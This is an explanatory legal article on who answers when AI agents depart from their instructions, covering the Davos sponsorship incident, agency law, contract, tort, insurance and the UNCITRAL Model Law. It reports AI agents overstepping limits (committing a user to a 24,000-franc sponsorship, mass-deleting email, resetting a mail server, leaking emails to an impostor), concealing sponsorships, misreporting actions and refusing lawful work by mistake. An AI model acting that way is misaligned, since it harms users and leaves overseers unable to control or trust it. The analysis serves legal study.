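# Who answers when an AI agent departs from its instructions: liability, insurance, contracts and the analogy with mens rea

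## When an AI agent does what it was not asked to do, who could be made to answer?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little or no human approval of each step. People and firms use agents to book travel, write software, answer customers and negotiate with strangers. Sometimes an agent does something that no reasonable reading of its instructions allows, and someone is left with a bill, a lost file or a damaged reputation. Contract terms, tort law, criminal law and insurance policies determine who bears that loss and whether anyone deserves punishment. Most of these rules long predate AI agents, and lawyers developed them for cases in which a human had acted.

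An incident from January 2026, described in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, illustrates many of the difficulties on a small scale. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he messaged an AI agent to ask it to arrange this, then went to bed. Overnight the agent searched the web for people connected to the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least a coffee with people Heyneman hoped to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but against Heyneman's original instructions it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman told the organisers he did not have the money, they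 threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

The article does not reproduce the message Heyneman typed, so it is unclear from the phrase "against his original instructions" whether he had ruled out spending or had simply never mentioned money. The difference could matter a good deal. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort liability that takes Davos as its first case, Yao (2026) writes that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a major payment. Whether or not he had ruled out spending, the sponsorship was a departure, meaning an act outside the reasonable meaning of the instructions. The reasonable meaning is what a sensible person in the agent's position would take the instructions to ask for and to forbid. Establishing that meaning in court is harder than the Davos facts make it look.

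### The parties and the chain of steps

Heyneman was the user, the person whose task the agent performed. The agent ran on Tasklet, a service from the San Francisco startup Shortwave. Shortwave was therefore the deployer, the firm that builds or runs a service on top of a model. The developer is the firm that trains the model, and the article does not name one for Tasklet. The businessman and the event's organisers were outsiders, who had no part in setting up the agent and could not see what Heyneman had told it.

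Real supply chains can be longer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law in technology, published a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement also counts data providers and hosting suppliers among the participants, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement. One company can hold several of these roles, for example by training a model and selling an agent that runs on it.

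The word "agent" causes confusion here because it already has a legal meaning. In agency law, a principal is a person on whose behalf and under whose control another acts. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition, under which the agent is also a "person" and must consent to the arrangement. An AI agent is not a person in law, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that current systems can give the agreement that an agency relationship needs. So although Heyneman looked like a principal and the software behaved like his representative, agency law may not apply to them unchanged.

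Yao breaks an agent's work into stages. The user gives an instruction, and the agent divides it into subgoals, selects and runs tools, evaluates the results, and sometimes revises the subgoals. Each use of a tool is a tool call, a request through which the model operates other software. In the Davos case, the agent presumably started with "get me a speaking slot", set subgoals such as finding influential people and opening negotiations, then ran searches and sent text messages, one of which accepted the sponsorship. With an ordinary chatbot the chain is much shorter, since a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

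Nobody had chosen the sponsorship when the chain began. Heyneman did not know that it was on offer, and Shortwave could hardly have predicted that particular conversation, but both had some opportunity to prevent the sponsorship. Heyneman could have set a spending limit, and may have done so. Shortwave could have made the agent stop and ask. Its chief executive, Andrew Lee, advises others to take much the same precaution by letting a bot draft any number of emails but checking each one before it is sent. Most of the evidence for who could have done what is in the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, agent steps, tool calls and approvals.

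### Four kinds of failure

From the outside, failures with quite different causes can look the same, and the differences bear on who ought to pay.

Sometimes the instruction itself is ambiguous. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. This leaves unclear whether the agent may use any platform, and whether and how often it must check in with the user. Gabison and Xian point out that some ambiguity is unavoidable because writing down every contingency in advance would be impossibly expensive. When an agent picks one plausible reading and the user meant another, it is not obvious that the agent has departed from its instructions, and the user's own drafting becomes relevant to who should answer.

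In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent attempts what the user asked but cannot do it well enough. The Star describes a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork permanently corrupted a file it was supposed to edit. In such a case, nobody disputes what the instruction meant. The complaint is about quality, much as it would be with a faulty machine or an incompetent contractor.

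The Davos case belongs to a third group, in which the agent uses an unauthorised means to reach an authorised end. Heyneman wanted a speaking slot, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get one. Yao distinguishes this from a substituted objective, where no chain of subgoals or tool calls connects the harmful step to the user's goal, or where the agent pursues a new final aim that the user never had a chance to accept. In Yao's analysis, the sponsorship counts as a means, even though it was unwelcome and expensive, provided the log shows that the agent chose it as a route to Davos.

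The remaining kind is the knowing departure, in which the evidence shows that the agent represented the act as forbidden or unwanted and did it anyway. Nothing in the published account of Davos points to this. Evidence of it would be a log in which, for example, the agent noted in its intermediate reasoning that the user had ruled out any payment, accepted the sponsorship in its next message, and left the price out of the morning summary. Such a departure is plausible, and Gabison and Xian list deception and scheming, in which a system pursues hidden aims while appearing to comply, among the behaviours that could defeat a user's oversight. But Yao regards the internal representations of a neural network as a dead end for tort law, because the science of reading them is not yet reliable enough for a court to depend on. If that is right, a knowing departure can be proved only from what the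 agent wrote down or visibly did.

Real incidents can be difficult to classify even with good facts. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, and it began deleting messages by the thousand. The same deletions could fall into any of four categories. If "organise" can fairly include clearing out old mail, the instruction was ambiguous. If the agent was trying to archive the messages and issued the wrong command, it was a capability failure. If it deleted them as a shortcut to a tidy inbox, it used an unauthorised means. If she had told it to delete nothing, and the log showed the agent restating that rule just before breaking it, the departure was a knowing one. Lee told CBS News that trouble of this general sort can also arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions, which would make the user at least part of the cause.

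### What contract, tort, criminal law and insurance do

Contract law enforces promises, and Whittaker describes contractual responsibilities as voluntarily assumed, unlike duties the law imposes regardless of consent. Two contracts could matter in the Davos case. One is the supposed sponsorship agreement, though the law of authority determines whether it bound Heyneman at all. The other is whatever terms he had accepted from Shortwave, which might determine who bears the cost when the agent goes wrong. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that firms in an AI supply chain will generally divide liability among themselves mainly by contract, and that AI as a subject poses no special difficulty for contract law. Contract is less help to outsiders, because they usually have no agreement with these firms.

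Tort law compensates people for injuries that others wrongfully cause them, even if no one made them a promise. Negligence, the most common basis for a claim, is the failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay however careful it was. The usual example is a defective product. Gabison and Xian explain that American law allows an injured person to claim against anyone in the supply chain, although courts often consider the maker's care when they judge a product's design. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the first party was not at fault, as when an employer pays for an injury that an employee carelessly caused on the job. An employer who carelessly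 hired or supervised that employee is also negligent.

Criminal law punishes blameworthy conduct. The state normally brings the case and seeks a conviction and a sentence rather than compensation. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", which is the state of mind that the crime's definition demands, such as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. These requirements are easy to apply when a person orders an agent to commit fraud, but harder when software performs the act while the only person who gave an instruction is asleep. Davos was not obviously one of the harder cases. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill from the state representative Adrielle Camuel that would confirm that AI cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability.

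Insurance spreads loss by using many policyholders' premiums to pay the few who suffer an event that the policy covers. Some policies reimburse the holder's own losses. Liability policies pay what the holder owes to somebody else, so they depend on contract or tort law to establish that the holder owes anything. Yao writes that insurance handles "who pays?", while liability rules deal with who is responsible and why. Yao also warns of moral hazard, the tendency of people with cover to take less care, unless liability depends on safeguards such as a confirmation step before an agent spends money. A policy might have compensated Heyneman in full without settling whether he owed the 24,000 francs.

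### Why the agent itself cannot pay

An AI agent cannot currently be a defendant under any of these bodies of law. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights, owe duties and answer for breaking them, and Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) find in *Law at the Speed of AI* that no AI system yet has that status. Companies are legal persons too, but a company has assets that a court can take, and its directors and employees can lose their jobs, face disqualification or become personally liable. An AI agent has no money of its own to compensate a victim and no body to imprison. Blycha and colleagues add that sanctioning an agent after the event has not been shown to affect what it does next.

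The closest thing to an exception is the decentralised autonomous organisation, an association that runs partly on software. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands allow these organisations to register as legal entities, but Blycha and colleagues note that the law still recognises only the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it.

Defendants have still tried to blame the AI system itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for the wrong information it had given a customer. The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. California's AB 316, a statute Yao discusses, addresses a related argument by preventing defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The statute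 does not specify how courts should divide responsibility among the remaining defendants.

Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is liable, and an AI tool cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce therefore concludes that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. A body such as a hospital, which owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, can also be liable, even if it was not careless in allowing the use of AI. Gabison and Xian, writing about the United States, are more willing to treat the user of an AI agent like an employer, at least where the user exercises enough control. The Taskforce's statement does not bind English judges, and Whittaker observes that very few AI liability cases have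 reached the courts, so neither position has been tested much.

Legislatures could make AI systems legal persons, but victims would probably not recover more money as a result. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split a business into many of them, each with very little capital, and a victim could recover only what the owner had put in. Many entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

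American states are mostly moving the other way. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person. These measures rule out the AI itself as a defendant but leave open which of the others should answer. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an Ohio bill would forbid AI systems to own property or bear liability, hold users liable for the harm their systems cause, and make developers and manufacturers liable only in certain circumstances. A Missouri bill, as summarised by the state's House of Representatives, would likewise hold the owner or user who directed the system responsible, though the developer could be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused the harm. If a loss of 24,000 francs counts as harm, both bills would place responsibility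 first on Heyneman. On Yao's view, by contrast, a general request for a speaking slot should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and the firms that left the agent free to make one may have to bear the cost.

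## How is the reasonable meaning of an instruction decided?

A court dealing with the sponsorship would have to work out what the short message Heyneman typed before going to bed allowed. Judges have faced much the same problem for centuries, because people send others to buy, sell and bargain for them on incomplete instructions. American lawyers usually take the test from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts and legislatures widely treat as authoritative, although it is not a statute.

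### The test for human agents

Actual authority is power to bind a principal that comes from what the principal told the agent. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has it if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done and bases that belief on the principal's words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, treats the reasonableness of the belief and its basis as separate requirements. An assistant who sincerely concludes from the boss's remark about the weather that the boss wants a yacht has no actual authority to buy one, because the belief is unreasonable. An assistant persuaded by a yacht dealer that the boss wants one also lacks actual authority, because the belief did not come from the boss.

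The agent must also actually hold the belief. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the Restatement's commentary, under which an agent lacks authority if it had no such belief or if its belief was unreasonable. So an agent who privately believed a purchase was forbidden cannot defend it by arguing that someone else might have read the instruction more generously.

Because no principal spells out everything, Section 2.02 extends actual authority to acts that the principal's words imply and to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives. This is called implied authority. In Open Casebook's example, a mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes does not need separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket and can probably order the parts, but has no authority to open a research laboratory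 for better brakes.

The usual practice in a trade supplies much of what an instruction leaves unsaid. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that an agent's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. *Dye v. Tamko*, a case noted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), is closer to what AI agents do every day. Homeowners hired roofers, who ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The court held the homeowners to those terms, because authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the conditions that came with them. An AI agent that ticks an "I accept" box while buying a train ticket is in much the same position as the roofers.

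A court applies the test as of the time the agent acted, so a principal who grants wide discretion and later regrets it is still bound by whatever was reasonable then. Under section 3.09, authority ends if events after the instruction should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Emergencies can instead expand an agent's authority. Kolt quotes commentary that lets an agent appoint a subagent, someone who does part of the agent's work, without the principal's consent if the principal can't be reached and the agent has to protect the principal's interests. An AI agent can message its user at any hour, so such emergencies should be rare, although the user may be asleep and not reply.

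In some circumstances an agent who is unsure must ask. But Kolt notes that a principal who has to answer questions all day has gained little by delegating. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, was supposed to seek permission before any significant or irreversible step, but it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and taxes, without asking. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses the eggs to illustrate how hard it is to apply implied authority when conditions change. A request for groceries normally implies getting them at the best price, but after an outbreak of bird flu an agent has to weigh paying an inflated price against failing to get a staple food.

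The duty of loyalty underlies all this. It obliges a human agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, so instructions can be short. Without it, as Kolt explains, a principal would have to anticipate and forbid every way the agent might exploit a gap in the wording.

### A clear instruction, a vague one and a silent one

In Riedl and Desai's example of a clear instruction, the principal tells the agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The instruction sets a spending limit and a deadline but doesn't name a carrier, so the agent has implied authority to choose one. If UPS costs $95 and the Postal Service $75, the agent can reasonably pick UPS because of recent problems with the mail. A $150 courier is outside the agent's authority, however good its service, and a human agent who used it would owe the principal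 the $50 difference. If the only service able to deliver by 10 a.m. cost $150, even this instruction would become unclear because the deadline and the limit would conflict, and a sensible agent would call the principal.

Kolt's instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting from $100,000, specifies an aim, a type of business, a starting sum and a rough deadline, but leaves almost everything else vague. Opening a seller's account, buying stock and paying for advertisements are incidental to running such a business. The agent can probably also choose the platform and goods, and a user who left that choice open cannot complain afterwards that it sold garden furniture rather than phone cases. But vagueness about the method does not make every method permissible. The $100,000 is most naturally read as a limit on what the user is prepared to lose, so borrowing another $50,000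 in the user's name would be a departure. Whether the agent may commit the whole sum to a single supplier is harder to decide. It should ask first, because sensible people would disagree, the user is presumably reachable, and asking takes very little effort compared with the money at stake.

The third instruction does not mention price, which is what causes the trouble. In Desai and Riedl's example, a principal hands an assistant a document and says that it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the Postal Service at $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, because the delivery was urgent, the principal gave no further direction and using FedEx is ordinary.

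If Heyneman's message also gave a goal without mentioning money, the answer should still be different from the one in the courier case. A courier's fee is an ordinary cost of sending a document, whereas a corporate sponsorship is a new kind of commitment, and 24,000 francs was more than this founder had. As far as the published account shows, the agent could also have left the offer open until morning. If Heyneman had run a bank that sponsored conferences every year, the same message might well have covered the same deal. Much therefore depends on what the agent knew about its user, which is one reason to log the information available to it as well as its actions.

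An instruction's silence about an act is sometimes easy to interpret because nobody would think to forbid the act. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Resetting the server cannot be incidental to deleting an email on any reading of the instruction, and no user should have to rule it out in advance.

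### Instructions that the user cannot see

A human assistant normally knows whose orders count. An AI agent works from the user's request and a system prompt, which is standing text the deployer places ahead of the request and users usually cannot read. The developer's training also shapes the agent's responses. These influences can conflict without the user finding out.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who asks for a phonograph at under $450. The agent buys a suitable one for $350, although another shop sells an identical model for $300. Its training may have led it to favour sellers committed to animal welfare, or the deployer may earn a commission from the more expensive shop. The purchase is within the budget, and the user may be delighted with it, but it is hard to believe that the instruction, fairly read, allowed the agent to choose a shop because it pays the deployer. As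 evidence that the problem is real, Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and models concealed the sponsorship from users.

Developers have published rules for how a model should rank conflicting instructions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, which Desai and Riedl analyse, platform-level rules come first, followed by the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer"), then the user's, and finally general guidelines. In one of OpenAI's examples, the deployer has told an assistant for a shop called Acme to steer conversations towards Acme's goods. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, OpenAI approves of a reply that declines and offers similar Acme products. Desai and Riedl conclude that if such an assistant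 were an agent in the legal sense, it would be Acme's agent and not the customer's.

OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Its announcement, "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", describes five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. This is noticeably closer to section 2.02, which treats the principal's words only as evidence of what the principal wants. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, less to deployers and less again to users, though the order is not strict. Deployers may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

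These documents are weak evidence of what a particular user meant, because the user did not write them and has probably never read them. They are better evidence against the firms. A deployer that knew its own instructions would outrank the user's can hardly claim that the agent misunderstood when it followed the deployer's. If a developer has publicly promised that deployers cannot turn its model against users, a user whose agent chased hidden commissions can cite that promise against the developer. A court would need the version of the document in force on the day of the act. It would also need the log, because a statement of intended behaviour does not prove what the agent did. Desai and Riedl would go further and have developers build agents to meet specific requirements, such as avoiding conflicts of interest in purchases, so that developers could later show they had met them.

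Where the instructions conflict, it seems sensible to apply the test separately to each party, without forcing a single answer. The Acme assistant follows the deployer's instruction but does not do what the customer asked. A court should not use a hidden system prompt to reinterpret the user's words, because the user cannot have meant something that only the deployer knew.

Instructions may also come from a stranger. A language model processes all its input text in the same way, and Cheong and colleagues report that agents still cannot reliably verify who is instructing them. In one case, a false display name was enough to obtain administrator access. In another, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner described the request as urgent. Under section 2.01, an impostor's instruction gives no actual authority, because it is not something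 the principal said or did. Cheong and colleagues also describe an agent that recognised it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request about files, but granted it anyway. If the log contains evidence of that recognition, the agent's action comes close to a knowing departure.

### Does agency law fit AI agents at all?

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet by whatever means they find, rather than as law for courts to apply directly to software. Software cannot consent to a relationship or be deterred by a lawsuit, but it can be held to limits that a human might ignore. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program makes requests of another. For example, an agent cannot buy blueberries from a shop whose system declines the order. They also want developers to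 train agents in loyalty and disclosure, alongside the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

This is persuasive for online shopping, where sellers and card companies already have controls. It is less persuasive for the Davos case, where the agent made its commitment to a businessman by text message and there was no seller's software to block it.

Kolt also finds agency law useful for identifying problems, but is much more doubtful that its remedies will work. Human agents behave partly because they want money, and an AI agent does not care about money by default. Giving it a financial interest would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty is meant to prevent. Supervision is difficult when the agent works faster than any person can check. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, so incentives would address the wrong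 problem.

Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy more firmly. They argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the developer, host, deployer and user all shape what an AI agent does. An employer gives a human agent orders from outside, but a developer shapes the model's reasoning itself, so the AI agent's loyalty to the user is divided before the user gives it any instructions. They also argue that AI agents miss instructions they should follow and follow instructions they should refuse.

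*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, uses two examples to show how quickly the roles become confused. In the first, a traveller books a flight through an airline's own AI agent. The software serves the traveller, but at best it acts for the airline, and the traveller is a third party. In the second, an imaginary literary agency uses AI to pitch manuscripts, and the author's legal agent is the agency, not the software. Calling the software a subagent does not help, because a subagent must be able to answer to the author personally and must put the author's interests above the agency's, whereas a deployer's prompt normally overrides a user's.

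The part of this objection that relies on models missing instructions may weaken. The evidence for it comes largely from systems from 2025 and earlier, and better models may follow instructions more faithfully. But divided control depends on who builds and runs the product, so a more capable model doesn't change it.

A court could accept most of this objection and still use the interpretive test. To decide what "get this document there by 9 a.m." permits, it needs the words, the circumstances and some idea of how a sensible person would understand them. The software doesn't have to be able to consent, own property or fear being sued. Kolt cites an argument by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that courts can attribute intentions to AI agents and apply objective standards to them, even if the agents have no intentions of their own. On that approach, the law still treats the AI agent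 as a tool, and the court compares the agent's act with the reasonable meaning of the instruction.

The test for human agents does not fully carry over to AI agents, because it includes a real belief, and nobody can yet establish reliably what an AI agent believes. Desai and Riedl hope that AI agents will be able to explain their choices, for instance that they picked FedEx because the user said "urgent" and set no limit, and that such explanations might help show whether an act was authorised. But Cheong and colleagues point to research in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they had reached their answers, so an explanation composed afterwards is poor evidence of belief. A court can leave belief out when it decides whether an agent departed from its instructions, and consider the agent's recorded reasoning only if someone alleges that the departure was knowing.

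The remedy does not carry over either, since an AI agent cannot repay an overspend as a human agent would. The user may still be bound by the deal even if the agent had no actual authority, because apparent authority depends on what the user led the other side to believe.

### When the instruction is unlawful

Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must comply with all *lawful* instructions. The underlying rule, as Riedl and Desai put it, is that a principal's authority never supersedes the law. Suppose that the user with $100,000 to invest tells the agent to post two hundred fake customer reviews, and that doing so is illegal. The user's meaning is clear, so a refusal departs from the instruction, but the departure is justified and the user should have no claim for the missing reviews.

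The justification covers little more than the refusal itself. According to Cheong and colleagues, a human agent who declines an instruction must tell the principal. An AI agent that pretended to have posted the reviews, or that quietly stopped running the whole shop, would not have this justification for departing from its instructions.

Human agents have a personal reason to refuse unlawful instructions, because they are liable for the crimes and torts they commit on a principal's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal discussed next, quotes that proposal's point that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have an independent duty to obey the law. AI agents have no such duty at present, so a principal could give an illegal task to an AI agent that faces no liability for carrying it out.

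O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call such helpers "AI henchmen". They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, and require firms to design agents that refuse illegal acts, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier writers had mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think current models make this unnecessary because they can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They see their proposal as complementing rules that make developers, deployers and users pay damages. It would matter most where officials have legal immunity and the threat of damages does little to deter them.

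The law on fake reviews gives an agent a clear reason to refuse, but many other laws are harder to apply this way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many legal rules depend on intent, a concept that does not apply straightforwardly to an AI system. Some conduct is also harmless when one person does it but damaging when many fast agents do it at once, so an agent could obey every existing rule and still cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

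An agent can also be wrong about the law. If it refuses to sell a product because it mistakenly thinks the sale is illegal, the refusal has no justification under section 8.09, because the instruction was lawful. The user has lost the sale because the agent departed from its instructions, even if it meant well. An agent that asks before refusing would avoid some of these losses, provided it does not simply accept the user's word about the law.

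## Is a user bound by a deal the agent was not meant to make?

Heyneman's agent probably had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship, but Heyneman could still have owed the 24,000 francs. The businessman in Switzerland saw a long exchange of messages that ended in acceptance, and never saw Heyneman's instruction. Under contract law, what the businessman could see generally matters more than what Heyneman privately wanted.

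Under the objective theory of contract, a court works out what a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood from someone's words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a standard American teaching case, a landowner wrote out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, then insisted that he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. If private intentions decided the matter, anyone who regretted a bargain could claim never to have meant it, and the other side would have no way to check.

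Apparent authority extends this protection to people who deal with a representative. Blycha and colleagues, who use the older name "ostensible authority", say it exists when the principal has represented to an outsider, by words or conduct, that the agent had authority, and the outsider has reasonably relied on that. An employee who has placed a company's orders for ten years can therefore bind it to another order, even if her boss privately told her yesterday to stop.

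The representation has to come from the principal, since agents cannot give themselves authority by claiming to have it. This requirement is easy to meet when an organisation deploys an AI agent to deal with the public. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a public department authorises an agent to handle grievances and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees, and the agent grants a refund within the limit on a false premise. The agent acted within its actual authority, and the citizen relied on the department's own representation. If the agent had refunded 8,000 rupees, it would have exceeded its actual authority, but a citizen who did not know about the limit could still argue that the department had put the agent in charge of refunds.

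Heyneman had made no such announcement to the businessman. If the texts seemed to come from Heyneman himself, the businessman had no reason to think about authority and could say that he was reading Heyneman's own words. If the agent introduced itself as an assistant, the businessman would have to identify something Heyneman did that made it reasonable to think the assistant could spend five figures. Letting an assistant contact people and negotiate is conduct, but it suggests authority to arrange a meeting more than authority to buy a sponsorship. Under apparent authority, an outsider could therefore be left without a contract just because the user never dealt with them directly.

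### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a more direct approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template for legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, whether or not its outputs are predictable. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that it avoided "autonomous" because the word might imply that software has a will of its own.

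Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed what the system did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, Article 7 applies that procedure between them. Otherwise, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and a court cannot refuse to do so merely because the outcome was unexpected.

According to the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the nature of the contract and usual practice in the trade. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step. A company that only offers the system as a service is not automatically the user, and the Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against that company.

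Article 7 attributes the output to a person rather than to the software, but other law determines whether that person is liable. This includes the ordinary law of mistake and, where a legislature has chosen to enact it, Article 8.

Article 8 begins from the principle that people who use automated systems in trade bear the risk of what those systems produce. It then makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if, in all the circumstances, two conditions are met:

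- the person held to have acted "could not reasonably have expected the action"; and
- the other side "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that this person did not expect it.

The first condition is objective, so the user's surprise proves little. A court looks at what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, given the type of transaction, the usual practice and any information the user had about the system. The guide records a view expressed during drafting that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had they known of the action from the outset. The second condition is met if the other side knew or if a reasonable person in its position ought to have known.

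UNCITRAL requires both conditions because, it explains, they reflect reasonable expectations and fair dealing. A user should not have to answer for messages that nobody in its position could have anticipated. But a seller who agreed to what looked like a normal bargain has done nothing wrong, and would lose the bargain if the user's surprise were enough to undo it. Article 8 applies whatever caused the surprise, whether the system worked as designed or there was a programming error, a transmission error or interference by a third party. It therefore treats an agent's departure from its instructions the same way as a capability failure.

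UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional by putting the whole article in square brackets in the text it adopted. During the drafting, the prevailing view was that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs, and that a special provision might interfere with domestic legal concepts and trade practice. Article 8 also fits poorly with UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract rules whatever medium the parties use. Others involved in the drafting thought some countries would find the provision useful.

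The first condition could become harder to meet as agents' failures become better known. Anyone who has read about Davos has a general expectation that an agent might overspend. If that were enough to fail the condition, Article 8 would protect almost nobody. The guide supports a narrower reading, because it directs courts to the circumstances of "the particular action". A user may know that agents sometimes buy the wrong thing and still have no reason to expect their own agent to sponsor a conference.

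The Model Law seems to have made little progress in legislatures. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft dated 28 May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner name no country that has enacted it and expect legislation to take time, because lawmakers plausibly have more urgent priorities. A slow start need not mean failure, since more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024.

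### The American statute and the European contract terms

The United States has had a statute on the subject for much longer, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without human review, can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if no individual knew what the program was doing. Article 5 of the Model Law has much the same effect.

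Section 10, on errors, is less help to someone like Heyneman. It allows a person who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent to cancel the transaction if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, as when a shopper types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. The person must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. Heyneman made no such slip, and the other side was a human being. Section 10 leaves his situation to other law, including the law of mistake. Under that law, a party who alone was mistaken generally has to show, among other things, that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. So what the other side should have noticed is likely to matter in America too, even without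 an equivalent of Article 8.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that companies could put into a long-term agreement or the rules of an online marketplace. The Institute's governing bodies have not yet approved the draft. The draft's basic rule, like Article 7's, is that whoever uses the system bears the legal effects of its actions. The parties then choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome" and what happens when one occurs.

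Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome. It can be one that falls outside the purposes set out in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set for the system. The third is close to what this reference calls a departure. Under the most generous option, an unexpected outcome frees the user automatically. Under a much weaker one, the user can object promptly, but the action still counts unless both sides agree to set it aside. Another frees the user only if they give prompt notice. A company that uses a system not on the agreed list can lose the exception and have to cover the other side's losses.

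The automatic version is more favourable to users than Article 8, because it can undo a deal even if the other side could not have known that anything was wrong. That seems fair between two companies that agreed the limits in advance and could adjust their prices for the risk, but it would be harsh on a stranger. Heyneman and the organisers had no earlier agreement, so terms like these could not have helped him.

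### Whose knowledge counts?

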